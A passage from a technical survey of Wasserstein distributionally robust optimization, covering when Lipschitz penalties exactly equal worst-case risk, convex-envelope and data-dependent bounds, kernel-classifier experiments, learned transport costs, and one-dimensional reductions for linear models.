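$$\mathbb E[\ell(\theta,Z)] - \mathbb E[\ell(\theta,\hat Z)] = \mathbb E[\ell(\theta,Z)-\ell(\theta,\hat Z)] \le L\,\mathbb E[c(Z,\hat Z)] \le L\varepsilon,$$

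and therefore

$$V(\varepsilon) \le \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(\theta,\hat z_i) + L\varepsilon .$$

The dual problem gives the same bound. When the dual multiplier is $\lambda = L$, moving a data point increases the loss by at most $\lambda$ times the transport cost, so the c-transform at each data point equals the loss there. Neither argument uses convexity or continuity.

When the cost is a norm, the support is convex and the loss is differentiable in the data, $L$ is the largest dual norm on the support of $\nabla_z \ell$, the gradient with respect to the data, not the parameters. For linear regression with absolute error $|y-\theta^\top x|$, this gradient has the same dual norm wherever it exists, and $L = \|(-\theta,1)\|_*$. If the adversary can change only the inputs $x$, then $L = \|\theta\|_*$. This is the 1-norm of $\theta$, the lasso penalty, when the transport cost is the ∞-norm,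 and the Euclidean length of $\theta$ when the cost is Euclidean distance. Robust training of such a model is ordinary regularised training with the budget as the weight on the penalty.

The gap between the two sides of the bound is convex in the budget because $V$ is concave in it. The gap is zero at budget zero and never decreases as the budget grows, so a penalty that is exact at one budget is also exact at every smaller one.

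### How far the loss keeps rising at the full rate

To attain the bound, the adversary must use its entire budget on moves that raise the loss by $L$ per unit of transport cost, or by a rate arbitrarily close to $L$. The reach of a training point is the largest transport cost of such a move from that point. It is zero if no such move exists and infinite if such moves exist at arbitrarily large cost. The penalty is exact if and only if the average reach of the training points is at least $\varepsilon$. The adversary can then move part of each point's mass to a distant destination at this rate until the budget runs out. Otherwise, it runs out of such moves first, and the rest of the budget raises the loss by less than $L$ per unit.

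The loss $\min(|z|,1)$ with transport cost $|z-\hat z|$ has $L=1$. If all the data lie at 0, moving a point to 1 raises its loss by 1 at a cost of 1. Moving it further costs more without raising the loss, so the reach is 1. For $\varepsilon \le 1$, the adversary moves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass to 1. The worst-case loss is then $\varepsilon$, which equals the penalty, so the gap is 0. For larger budgets, the worst-case loss stays at 1 and the gap is $\varepsilon - 1$.

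If all the data are at 1, the loss is already at its maximum, so the worst-case loss is 1 at every budget, which is $\varepsilon$ below the bound of $1+\varepsilon$. With half the data at each point, the average reach is 0.5, and the penalty is exact for budgets up to 0.5.

So whether the penalty is exact can depend on the data and the budget as well as on the loss. But if the loss is convex in the data, the cost is a norm, and the adversary may move data anywhere in the space, the penalty is exact for any data and any budget. Such a loss has a slope as close to $L$ as desired at some point in some direction. A convex function lies above its tangents, so the loss keeps rising at least that fast beyond that point. From any training point, the ratio of rise to distance in that direction tends to at least that slope, so every reach is infinite. The adversary approaches the bound by moving less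 and less mass farther and farther away, as it did with $\max\{0,z-1\}$.

This argument fails on a restricted support, where the penalty can be too large, as in the earlier example of $|z|$ on an interval. The same problem arises for images whose pixels must lie between 0 and 1.

The argument for convex losses uses only their steepness far from the data. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, describe a condition called tightness at infinity, which they credit to Gao, Chen and Kleywegt. It requires that from every training point there is a sequence of points, ever farther away, along which the ratio of the increase in loss to the distance tends to $L$. In the terms of the previous section, the growth rate $\kappa$ equals $L$. For norm costs on the whole space, this condition is also necessary for the penalty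 to be exact at every budget, because the slope of $V$ falls towards $\kappa$ as the budget grows.

The Lipschitz penalty can be exact even when the loss is not convex. For example, the graph of $\big||z|-1\big|$ is a W with a peak at 0, but the loss rises at rate 1 everywhere beyond $\pm1$, so the penalty is exact for every sample and every budget.

A more useful nonconvex case is the truncated pinball loss for linear classifiers. Write $t = y\,\theta^\top x$ for the margin of a point with label $y=\pm1$, which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is

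$$h(t)=\begin{cases}1-t & \text{if } t\le 1,\\ \tau_1(t-1) & \text{if } 1<t<1+\tau_2,\\ \tau_1\tau_2 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $0\le\tau_1\le1$ and $\tau_2\ge0$. It charges a little for points that are far on the correct side, and the cap on that charge makes it nonconvex. With fixed labels and a norm cost on the inputs, Chu and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is the average loss plus $\|\theta\|_*\varepsilon$ for every positive budget. The cap does no harm because it applies to confidently correct points, while errors still cost more without limit. A cap on large errors, as in the truncated absolute loss, reduces the growth rate to zero, and the penalty then overshoots at large budgets.

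Similar closed forms exist when the ambiguity set limits, instead of the average distance moved, either an expectile of that distance or its conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the values above a chosen quantile. Li and Mao (2022) derive them in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* for losses that are convex and Lipschitz in the data, on an unrestricted support.

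### Bounding the gap with a convex envelope

For a general nonconvex loss $\ell$, the penalty can overstate the risk. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) bounds the gap by comparing $\ell$ with its convex envelope $\bar\ell$, the greatest closed convex function that nowhere exceeds $\ell$. For example, the envelope of $\big||z|-1\big|$ is 0 between $-1$ and $1$ and equals the loss elsewhere.

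Their Theorem 1 assumes a cost $c(z-\hat z)$ that is a norm or an asymmetric relative of one, and an upper semicontinuous loss with a finite Lipschitz constant. The data may come from any distribution under which the loss has a finite mean. If $\bar L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the envelope, then

$$0\ \le\ \text{gap}\ \le\ L\varepsilon - \max\Big\{0,\ \bar L\varepsilon - \mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[\ell(\theta,\hat Z)-\bar\ell(\theta,\hat Z)\big]\Big\}.$$

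The loss is never below its envelope, so its worst-case value is at least the envelope's worst-case value, which by the convex case is the envelope's average plus $\bar L\varepsilon$. The worst-case loss is also at least the average loss. Subtracting the larger of these two lower bounds from the upper bound gives the formula. If the loss is convex in the data, it equals its envelope and the gap is zero. When labels are fixed, the same result holds with the envelope taken over the inputs alone.

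For $\min(|z|,1)$ the theorem gives only a weak bound. A convex function on the whole line that is bounded above must be constant, so the envelope is 0, $\bar L$ is 0, and the theorem allows any gap up to $\varepsilon$. The gap reaches $\varepsilon$ for the data at 1 but is zero for the data at 0 when the budget is at most 1, and the theorem gives the same bound in both cases. The envelope is also constant for every other bounded loss on an unrestricted space, so the bound is equally weak there.

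Proposition 1 of Cranko and colleagues bounds the largest gap over all reference distributions on a given set. It replaces the average height of the loss above its envelope with the greatest height, and states that the bound is tight when the loss attains its maximum on the set. The proof places all the data at a maximiser, where the adversary can gain nothing and the gap is the whole penalty. This works if the point maximises the loss over the entire space, but the 2020 preprint assumes only a maximum on the chosen set, which is too weak. For example, on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, the loss $\big||z|-1\big|$ attains its maximum at 0, and the formula gives a largest gap of $\min\{\varepsilon,1\}$. The true gap is zero for every distribution, because this loss still rises at its steepest rate as $|z|\to\infty$.

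For norm costs on $\mathbb R^d$, the same reasoning gives a sharper and simpler bound. Because the envelope is convex, far from the data it rises at a rate of $\bar L$, or nearly $\bar L$, in some direction. The loss lies above the envelope, so an adversary who moves a tiny share of the mass far in that direction gains at least $\bar L$ per unit of transport cost in the limit. The gap is therefore at most $(L-\bar L)\varepsilon$, which is never larger than the bound in Theorem 1 and is zero for $\big||z|-1\big|$.

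### Slopes measured from the training points

The derivation of the upper bound only ever compares a destination with a training point. It does not matter how steep the loss is between two places where there are no data. Chu and colleagues build on this with what they call a weak Lipschitz property, which requires

$$|\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)| \le L_N\,c(z,\hat z_i)$$

for every training point $\hat z_i$ and every $z$. The constant $L_N$ is never larger than the usual one and can be finite when the usual one is infinite. The cost can be any nonnegative measurable function that is zero when nothing moves.

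In the threshold example, the usual constant is infinite because points just below 1 can move to 1 at arbitrarily small transport cost, which raises the loss by 1. For example, moving from 0.999 to 1 has a transport cost of $10^{-6}$. From the data at 0, however, raising the loss requires a transport cost of at least 1, so $L_N = 1$ and the bound is $\varepsilon$, which is exact for $\varepsilon \le 1$.

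Chu and colleagues give the example of the one-dimensional hard sigmoid, which is 0 up to $-1$, rises with slope $1/2$, and is 1 from $1$ onwards. With distance as the transport cost, the worst-case loss for data at 0 is $1/2+\varepsilon/2$ up to a budget of 1. For data at $-3$, the adversary must move mass a distance of 2 before the loss starts to rise. Moving it all the way to 1, a distance of 4, is optimal, so $L_N = 1/4$ and the worst-case loss is $\varepsilon/4$ up to a budget of 4. The usual Lipschitz constant, $1/2$, would give twice as much.

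Their sufficient condition for equality is that, for rates arbitrarily close to $L_N$, every training point has a destination at a cost of at least $\varepsilon$. This requires every reach to be at least the budget, but equality only needs the average reach to be that large. In the earlier example with half the data at 0 and half at 1, the points at 1 have no useful destination, yet the penalty is exact up to a budget of 0.5. The absolute value in the definition is also stricter than necessary, because decreases in the loss do not help the adversary. If all the data in that example are at 1 and only increases count, the constant is 0 and the bound becomes exact.

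The freedom to choose the cost can produce penalties that no norm would. Take the squared error $(y+\theta^\top x)^2$, which has no finite Lipschitz constant relative to a norm. Write $b=(\theta,1)$ and $z=(x,y)$, so that the loss is $(b^\top z)^2$. Then

$$(b^\top z)^2-(b^\top\hat z)^2 = b^\top(z-\hat z)\; b^\top(z+\hat z) \le \|b\|_2^2\ \|z-\hat z\|_2\,\|z+\hat z\|_2 .$$

With the last product of norms as the transport cost, the loss has Lipschitz constant $\|\theta\|_2^2+1$. Chu and colleagues prove that the penalty is exact, so the robust problem is ridge regression. The cost is not convex in $z$. It is zero between $z$ and $-z$, and the loss is the same at both points.

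### Wasserstein balls of higher order

In a Wasserstein-$p$ ball of radius $r$, the average distance moved is at most $r$, so the average loss plus $Lr$, with $L$ measured per unit of distance, is still an upper bound for every $p\ge1$. But it is exact far less often when $p>1$. Suppose the loss is $\max\{0,z-1\}$, all the data are at 0, and $p=2$. The gain per unit of squared distance is largest at $z=2$, where it is $1/4$, so the worst-case loss is $r^2/4$ for $r$ up to 2. At $r=0.2$ this is 0.01, while the Lipschitz bound is 0.2. Moving a tiny amount of mass very far made the penalty exact for $p=1$, but it gains little here because the ball limits the average squared distance.

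For losses that are themselves powers, an exact formula often survives in a different form. Suppose $\ell=\psi^p$, where $\psi$ is nonnegative and has Lipschitz constant $L$ per unit of distance. Minkowski's inequality (the triangle inequality for $p$-th-power averages) then gives

$$V^{1/p}\ \le\ \Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)\Big)^{1/p}+Lr .$$

Chu and colleagues show that equality holds for linear regression with squared error and $p=2$. Robust training then minimises the root mean squared error plus $r\,\|(-\theta,1)\|_*$, a variant of the square-root lasso. In the worst case, each data point moves by a distance proportional to its residual.

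For smooth losses, Shafiee and colleagues replace the largest slope anywhere by the slopes at the data. When $p=2$ and the loss is twice continuously differentiable with bounded second derivatives, their bound is

$$V \le \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)+r\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta,\hat z_i)\|_*^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{r^2}{2}\,\mathrm{lip}(\nabla_z\ell),$$

where $\mathrm{lip}$ denotes a Lipschitz constant. It comes from a Taylor expansion of the loss along each move. For larger whole numbers $p$ there is one term for each derivative up to order $p-1$, and the last term, $\frac{r^p}{p!}\,\mathrm{lip}(D^{p-1}\ell)$, uses the Lipschitz constant of the $(p-1)$-th derivative. The result also holds for any transport cost that is at least the $p$-th power of a norm, with $r=\varepsilon^{1/p}$, under mild conditions.

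The second-order bound can be much smaller than the Lipschitz bound. For the loss $1-\cos z$ with all the data at 0 and $r=0.1$, the Lipschitz bound is 0.1. The gradient is zero at 0, so the second-order bound is $0.1^2/2=0.005$. Moving all the mass by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.004996, so the second-order bound is nearly tight.

This bound justifies the common practice of penalizing the size of the gradient at the data, as long as the last term is kept. Without that term, the sum is accurate only for small $r$. Even with it, the bound can overstate the risk, because the norm of a second derivative discards its sign, so downward curvature counts as upward. Shafiee and colleagues give an example with the loss $-z^2/2$, data at 0 and $p=3$, where the adversary can gain nothing but the bound is $r^2/2$.

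### Reduction to one dimension

Recent work treats the Lipschitz penalty as a special case of a stronger result, which compares two adversaries. The first moves the data in a high-dimensional space, within a Wasserstein-$p$ ball of radius $r$ around the data distribution. The second moves the losses along the real line, within a ball of radius $Lr$ around the distribution of the training losses. *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly* (Huang, Li and Mao, 2025) characterises when the two adversaries are equally powerful, a property called projection equivalence.

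Whether projection equivalence holds depends on the risk measure, which turns a distribution of losses into a number such as the mean, the median or another quantile. For the mean, the one-dimensional adversary shifts every loss up by $Lr$, so projection equivalence holds exactly when the worst-case mean loss equals the original mean loss plus $Lr$. Huang and colleagues mostly study a stronger requirement, that projection equivalence hold for a whole class of risk measures at once, for every reference distribution and every radius.

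| Risk measures | Order $p$ | Condition on the loss | Losses that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| all that depend only on the distribution of losses | any | from every point, the loss can rise by exactly $Lr$ and fall by exactly $Lr$ within every distance $r$ | only affine functions, under the Euclidean norm |
| all monotone ones | any | from every point, the loss can rise by exactly $Lr$ within every distance $r$ | among convex losses, maxima of affine functions whose gradients all have dual norm $L$ |
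| a given coherent one, such as the mean | 1 | slope $L$ at infinity (sufficient) | all convex Lipschitz losses and many nonconvex ones |

A monotone measure never falls when every loss rises. Coherent measures are a narrower class that rewards diversification. The condition in the second row is necessary even for a single quantile below the maximum.

The absolute error $|y-\theta^\top x|$ satisfies the second condition, but the hinge loss, which is flat for well-classified points, does not. The Lipschitz penalty is still exact for the expected hinge loss when $p=1$. A Lipschitz penalty can therefore be exact for the expected loss even when the first two conditions fail.

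The loss $\big||z|-1\big|$ with all the data at 0, $p=1$ and radius 1 illustrates the difference. In the one-dimensional problem, where the adversary perturbs the losses directly, it could raise half of them from 1 to 3, which raises the median to 3. In the original space, the same budget moves half the mass a distance of 2, over which the loss falls to 0 and then returns to 1. The worst-case median is therefore 1, while the worst-case mean is 2, which matches the penalty formula.

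For $p>1$ the strict condition does apply to the mean. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a loss convex in the data, the average plus $Lr$ is exact for every reference distribution and radius if and only if the loss is a maximum of affine functions whose gradients all have dual norm $L$. The bound was so loose for $\max\{0,z-1\}$ because its two pieces have slopes 0 and 1.

### Computing the constant for networks and kernel classifiers

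Using the penalty with a neural network loss requires computing $L$ or bounding it from above. Cranko and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Scaman and Virmaux that computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard. Because rectified linear units do not increase distances, the product of the weight matrices' norms is an upper bound, but it can be very loose. For example, a block that computes $\max\{0,z\}-\max\{0,-z\}$ returns $z$ unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its two weight matrices each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. Ten such blocks in a row still return $z$, but the product is 1,024.

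Searching for steep gradients can instead underestimate the Lipschitz constant, because the search can miss the steepest point, and a constant that is too small gives no guarantee. Even the true constant may overstate the risk, since the network may be steepest only in a bounded region that training data rarely lie next to.

Cranko and colleagues instead study kernel classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum $f(x)=\frac1m\sum_a\gamma_a k(x^a,x)$ of its similarities to $m$ stored points. With a Gaussian kernel, such sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Capping the gradient norm at many random inputs is a convex constraint on the weights $\gamma$, but the number of inputs needed may grow exponentially with the dimension.

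They get around this by using the geometry of the kernel's function space. Each partial derivative of $f$ at $x$ is the inner product of a fixed function $g_j$ with a function of norm 1 that depends on $x$. The squared gradient norm is therefore at most the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products $\langle g_i,g_j\rangle$ for every $x$. Keeping that eigenvalue below $L^2$ is again a convex constraint on $\gamma$. For Gaussian and other kernels that factor over the coordinates, the off-diagonal entries have exact formulas, and only the diagonal entries have to be estimated by random sampling, one coordinate at a time. For Gaussian and periodic kernels, about $1/\delta^2$ samples keep the true eigenvalue below $L^2+\delta$ with high probability, up to factors that grow logarithmically with the dimension. In their tests, this eigenvalue gave a much tighter bound on the slope than the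 function's Hilbert norm did.

They also checked how much the penalty overstates the damage of an actual attack. A pointwise attack that moves every input by at most $r$ has an average transport cost of at most $r$, so the Lipschitz penalty also bounds the damage it does. They drew 100 random Gaussian kernel functions, each with 100 centres from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and weights between $-2$ and $2$. The penalised average loss was close to the loss under a gradient-based attack. This is encouraging because a Gaussian kernel function flattens out far from its centres, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the penalty is exact for it at every budget. But the weights were random, so the result may not carry over to trained functions.

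The main experiment, from 2020, compared the kernel classifiers with two neural networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The first two data sets had 54,000 training images each and CIFAR-10 had 45,000, and all three had 10,000 test images. Both networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and training kept their weight matrices close to orthonormal to control the networks' Lipschitz constants. One network used rectified linear units and the other used units that sort their inputs in pairs. All four methods had a Lipschitz cap of 100 for attacks in the Euclidean norm and 1,000 for attacks in the ∞-norm. The attacks took 100 gradient steps within a distance of 1 to 6 in the Euclidean norm, or 0.1 to 0.6 in the ∞-norm. A Euclidean distance of 6, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, changes each pixel by about 0.21 on a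 scale from 0 to 1.

The Gaussian kernel classifier was more accurate under attack than both networks on all three data sets and in both norms. The inverse kernel classifier only matched the network with rectified linear units. When the Euclidean limit rose to 8, the attack turned all ten sampled MNIST digits into any chosen class, and the altered images looked to people like the new class. This suggests that the attack was working properly and that the robustness at smaller distances was not just due to the attack failing to find good gradients.

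These results are weaker evidence for the penalty than they look. For CIFAR-10, both training and attacks used 512 features from an already trained network, so the comparison did not test changes to the photographs themselves. The baselines were other Lipschitz-constrained models and did not include networks trained on attacked images. Cranko and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a local search for the steepest gradient, starting from 15 random points. This cut the number of samples by about a factor of ten, but their theorem does not cover this search. Accuracy under one attack is also only an upper limit on accuracy under the best attack. Computing good constants was still an open problem in 2024, when Chu and colleagues left an efficient method for their smaller, data-dependent constant to future research.

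With a norm cost and unrestricted inputs, the penalty is exact at every budget for linear models with absolute, quantile, Huber, hinge, logistic or truncated pinball loss. The root form of the penalty is also exact at every budget for linear regression with squared error and $p=2$. For bounded losses, such as 0-1 and truncated losses, the penalty is exact only up to a budget that depends on the data, and above that budget it is an upper bound. For neural networks, the penalty is an upper bound if it uses an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. It is a heuristic if the constant is estimated from sampled gradients or local search. For Gaussian kernel classifiers, the random-sampling method gives an upper bound with high probability, but the faster version used in the experiments is a heuristic.

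## General transport costs and linear models with nonconvex losses

When the transport cost is a norm, robust training of many linear models amounts to adding a penalty on the weights, and the norm determines the penalty. Choosing the transport cost therefore means deciding which changes in the data are plausible. Norms can express only some of these judgements, because they assign a shift the same cost wherever it starts and allow every feature to change at a finite cost. More general transport costs remove both limits, and they often remain tractable for linear models because the loss depends on a data point only through one number.

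### What a transport cost can express

For the weighted Euclidean transport cost $c(z,\hat z)=\big(\sum_j w_j^2(z_j-\hat z_j)^2\big)^{1/2}$, the dual norm is $\big(\sum_j \theta_j^2/w_j^2\big)^{1/2}$, so a larger $w_j$ reduces the penalty on $\theta_j$. When $w_j$ is infinite, the adversary cannot change feature $j$, and $\theta_j$ drops out of the penalty. This suits a feature that contains no error, such as the constant used for the intercept. When $w_j$ is zero, the cost is only a seminorm, and the adversary can change feature $j$ without increasing the cost. With absolute error and unrestricted data, the worst-case loss is then infinite unless $\theta_j=0$, so the learner has to ignore the feature. This may be appropriate for a nuisance feature, such as the brand of scanner that took a medical image.

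Infinite costs can also depend on the starting point. Shafiee and colleagues give the example of a cost that is zero inside a set $A(\hat z)$ around each training point and infinite outside it. The adversary can then move each point anywhere within its set, whatever the budget. If every $A(\hat z)$ is a ball of the same radius, this is a pointwise attack. High but finite costs limit how much mass the adversary can move. If moving any training point into some region costs at least $C$ per unit of mass, no distribution in the ambiguity set gives that region a probability above $\varepsilon/C$. A constant cost of 1 for every change is not convex. It makes the discrepancy equal to the total variation distance and lets the adversary move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass anywhere.

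For labels, one can add a fixed price $\kappa$ for a flip to the cost of moving the inputs:

$$c\big((x,y),(\hat x,\hat y)\big)=\|x-\hat x\|+\kappa\,\mathbb 1\{y\ne\hat y\}.$$

If flipping a label has transport cost $\kappa$, a budget of $\varepsilon$ lets the adversary flip at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\kappa$ of the labels. Suppose a linear classifier has hinge loss $h(m)=\max\{0,1-m\}$, where $m$ is the margin, and the inputs are unrestricted. If $\lambda\ge\|\theta\|_*$, moving an input never raises the loss by more than $\lambda$ times the transport cost, so the adversary can gain only by flipping labels, and the c-transform is $\max\{h(m),\,h(-m)-\lambda\kappa\}$. If $\lambda<\|\theta\|_*$, the c-transform is infinite. A flip raises the loss most at the points that the model classifies correctly with the largest margins. At a margin of 3, it raises the loss from 0 to 4, but at a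 margin of 0.5 it raises the loss only from 0.5 to 1.5. An infinite $\kappa$ rules out flips and leaves the ordinary penalty $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$.

Prices can also vary from place to place. Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study the local Mahalanobis cost

$$c(z,\hat z)=(z-\hat z)^\top A(\hat z)\,(z-\hat z),$$

where $A(\hat z)$ is a positive definite matrix for each starting point. Their motivating example is a portfolio. Option prices reveal how much volatility the market expects, which may differ from past volatility. Where the market expects large moves, a low transport cost lets the adversary explore them. They set the matrices from an index of implied volatility in a study based on several years of S&P 500 data.

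### Learning the cost from data

The user must choose the weights, the flip cost or the matrices in the transport cost. In 2017 Blanchet, Kang, Murthy and Zhang proposed first fitting a Mahalanobis distance to the data, with higher transport costs in the directions that most affect performance, and then solving the robust problem. Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, combine the two steps so that the loss guides the choice of transport cost.

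Ohnemus and colleagues look for the transport cost with the lowest worst-case loss among those whose ambiguity sets contain the true distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$. Without this coverage condition, the best choice would be an arbitrarily high transport cost for every move, which leaves almost nothing in the ambiguity set except the sample. The true distribution is unknown, so they approximate the condition with the bootstrap. They draw new samples with replacement from the original one and require about a fraction $1-\beta$ of them to lie within the transport budget of the original sample.

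Their algorithm alternates between solving the robust problem for a given cost and updating the parameters of that cost. It solves the robust problem as a conic program, a type of convex program that includes linear and semidefinite programs. It then differentiates the solution with respect to the cost parameters, adds a penalty for violating the coverage condition, and takes a gradient step. The cost may be a Mahalanobis distance, a function of a norm or a weighted sum of several candidate costs. If the robust solution is always unique and certain regularity conditions hold, the method converges to a critical point of the penalised problem, which need not be its global minimum.

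The main portfolio test measured conditional value-at-risk on 50 simulated Gaussian distributions of returns on three assets, with ten samples from each. On average, the learned transport cost lowered both the worst-case risk and the risk under the true distribution compared with the initial cost, and the gains were larger for small samples. The ambiguity set still contained the true distribution with high probability, but without the coverage penalty it could shrink enough to exclude that distribution. Average gains were similar for linear regression with absolute error, tested on ten distributions with ten samples each.

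These are small problems with losses that are convex in the data, and the coverage condition is unproven. The same sample is used to select the transport cost and to check its coverage, which can lead to the optimism that robust training should prevent. Ohnemus and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap is a heuristic here and leave a rigorous bound to future work.

### One-dimensional search for linear predictors

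The choice of transport cost also affects the computation. Consider losses of the form $\ell(\theta,z)=L(\langle\theta,z\rangle)$, where $L$ is a function of one variable and $\langle\theta,z\rangle$ is the model's score. Regression fits this form if $z$ includes the target and $\theta$ gives it weight $-1$, as does classification with fixed labels if the score is the margin.

The adversary can raise the loss only by changing the score. Under a norm, changing the score by $t$ requires a move of length at least $|t|/\|\theta\|_*$, and some move achieves this length. So for $c(z,\hat z)=\|z-\hat z\|^p$ on an unrestricted space and $\theta\neq0$,

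$$\sup_{z}\big\{L(\langle\theta,z\rangle)-\lambda\|z-\hat z\|^p\big\}=\sup_{t\in\mathbb R}\Big\{L(\langle\theta,\hat z\rangle+t)-\lambda\,\frac{|t|^p}{\|\theta\|_*^p}\Big\}.$$

Shafiee and colleagues prove this for every norm, every $p\ge1$ and any $L$, convex or not, so a search over thousands of features reduces to a search over one number, which can be done on a fine grid. In a version of the threshold example with many features, the loss is 1 if $|\langle\theta,z\rangle|\ge1$, all data are at 0, and the transport cost is squared distance. Moving mass to the threshold has a transport cost of $1/\|\theta\|_*^2$ per unit, so the worst-case loss is $\min\{1,\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*^2\}$.

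One application that Shafiee and colleagues mention is phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal $\theta$ from measurements of $\langle\theta,x\rangle^2$ that have lost the sign. With the loss $|\langle\theta,x\rangle^2-y|$, which is not convex in $x$ or in $\theta$, the one-dimensional search even has a closed formula. Suppose the adversary can change only $x$, at a cost of squared distance. Write $s=\langle\theta,\hat x\rangle$ and $\mu=\lambda/\|\theta\|_*^2$. The absolute value is the larger of two quadratics in $t$, and maximising each one separately gives, for $\mu>1$,

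$$\max\Big\{\frac{\mu}{\mu-1}s^2-\hat y,\ \ \hat y-\frac{\mu}{\mu+1}s^2\Big\}.$$

For one measurement with $\theta=\hat x=\hat y=1$ and a budget of 0.01, the dual objective is $0.01\mu+1/(\mu-1)$. Its minimum is 0.21, at $\mu=11$. Moving $x$ from 1 to 1.1 uses the whole budget and gives the same loss, $1.1^2-1=0.21$.

The formula evaluates any given signal exactly, but the loss is still nonconvex in the parameters, so gradient descent on $\theta$ and $\lambda$ can stop at a poor local minimum, as it can in ordinary phase retrieval.

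### Why curvature in the cost helps

Even a one-dimensional search can have several local maxima, but a quadratic cost leaves only one when the multiplier $\lambda$ is large enough. Suppose $L$ is convex and its slope changes at a rate of at most $M$. The function to maximise over $t$ is $L(s+t)-\lambda t^2/\|\theta\|_*^2$, whose curvature is at most $M-2\lambda/\|\theta\|_*^2$. This bound is negative when $\lambda>M\|\theta\|_*^2/2$, so the function is strictly concave and has a single peak.

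Small budgets lead to large multipliers. For squared error, the optimal multiplier is

$$\lambda^*=\|\theta\|_*^2+\|\theta\|_*\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\varepsilon}},$$

which grows like $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ as the budget shrinks. Shafiee and colleagues prove similar bounds for other smooth convex losses. If $R$ is the largest dual norm among the allowed parameters and $G$ is the smallest value of the average squared slope $\mathbb E[L'(\langle\theta,\hat Z\rangle)^2]$ among them, then any budget below $G/(RM)^2$ guarantees an optimal multiplier in the concave region.

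Blanchet and colleagues obtain a stronger result for the local Mahalanobis cost. At each training point, $(\theta^\top A(\hat z)^{-1}\theta)^{1/2}$ replaces the dual norm, and the search remains one-dimensional. They rescale the multiplier by $\sqrt\varepsilon$ so that it stays moderate as the budget shrinks. They prove that, near the optimum, the dual objective is strongly convex in the parameters and the rescaled multiplier together, with curvature bounded below by a positive constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes a small budget, a twice differentiable convex $L$ with at most quadratic growth and some local curvature, and data that have finite fourth moments and satisfy a nondegeneracy condition.

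Ordinary training may lack this curvature. If two features are always equal, the average loss depends only on the sum of their weights, so it is constant along any line where that sum is fixed. But an adversary that can change the features separately can raise the loss more when one weight is zero than when the two are equal. With squared error, for example, the penalty term $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_2$ is smallest, for a given sum, when the weights are equal.

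Because of this curvature, stochastic gradient descent reaches an error of order $\delta$ in about $1/\delta$ iterations, each with a short line search, whereas ordinary training without strong convexity may need about $1/\delta^2$. The reference distribution need not be a finite sample. In the worst case, each point moves as a whole along a straight line, and farther as the budget grows. This is easier to interpret than the worst case under a norm cost, where the adversary often sends a tiny amount of mass towards infinity.

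### Toland's duality for nonconvex costs

The one-dimensional formula for nonconvex losses requires a cost that is a power of a norm. For a convex $L$, a different argument allows almost any cost. It uses a duality for differences of functions due to John Toland. The conjugate of $L$ is $L^*(\gamma)=\sup_s\{\gamma s-L(s)\}$, and $c^*(u,\hat z)=\sup_z\{\langle u,z\rangle-c(z,\hat z)\}$ is the conjugate of the cost. If $L$ is convex and lower semicontinuous, then for $\lambda>0$

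$$\sup_z\big\{L(\langle\theta,z\rangle)-\lambda c(z,\hat z)\big\}=\sup_{\gamma}\big\{\lambda c^*(\gamma\theta/\lambda,\hat z)-L^*(\gamma)\big\}.$$

The proof uses the fact that such an $L$ is the supremum of the lines $\gamma s-L^*(\gamma)$. Substituting these lines turns the left side into a supremum over both $z$ and $\gamma$, which can be taken in either order. For a fixed slope $\gamma$, the supremum over $z$ is of a linear function minus the cost, so it is given by the conjugate of the cost. That conjugate often has a formula even if the cost is not convex.

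The search over $\gamma$ may still have several local maxima, but it is one-dimensional. The c-transform is jointly convex in $\theta$ and $\lambda$ because, for each fixed $z$, the expression on the left is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $\lambda$. The best $\gamma$ also gives a subgradient, so gradient methods can train the model to a global optimum.

In this sense, Shafiee and colleagues can handle a nonconvex loss or a nonconvex cost, but not both at once. Training remains a convex problem when the cost is nonconvex and $L$ is convex, but when $L$ is nonconvex and the cost is a norm, only the adversary's search becomes easy.

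The idea extends to convex losses that depend on $k$ linear scores, and the search then has $k$ dimensions. For a linear classifier of the ten digits, the search has ten dimensions instead of 784, the number of pixels in each image.

### A portfolio problem in full

Shafiee and colleagues analyse an investor who wants the highest long-run growth. Let $z_i$ be the total return of asset $i$, meaning the value after one month of one unit of money invested in it. The investor puts a fraction $\theta_i$ of their wealth into each asset $i$, so their wealth is multiplied by $\langle\theta,z\rangle$ over the month. If monthly returns are independent and follow the same distribution, the best long-run strategy minimises the expected value of $-\log\langle\theta,z\rangle$.

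A norm cost makes the robust version useless. Moving a little mass to $z=0$, where every asset loses everything, has a finite cost and produces an infinite loss. Shafiee and colleagues therefore choose

$$c(z,\hat z)=\sum_i\big|\log(z_i/\hat z_i)\big|.$$

Halving a return has a transport cost of $\log 2\approx0.69$ whatever its starting value, and reducing it to zero has infinite cost. This cost is not convex in $z$ because the logarithm flattens as returns grow.

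The conjugate of the loss is $L^*(\gamma)=-1-\log(-\gamma)$ for $\gamma<0$. The conjugate of the cost is $\sum_i h(u_i\hat z_i)$, where $h(a)=a$ for $a$ between $-1$ and 0, $h(a)=-1-\log(-a)$ for $a<-1$, and $h$ is infinite for positive $a$. Toland's formula gives the c-transform

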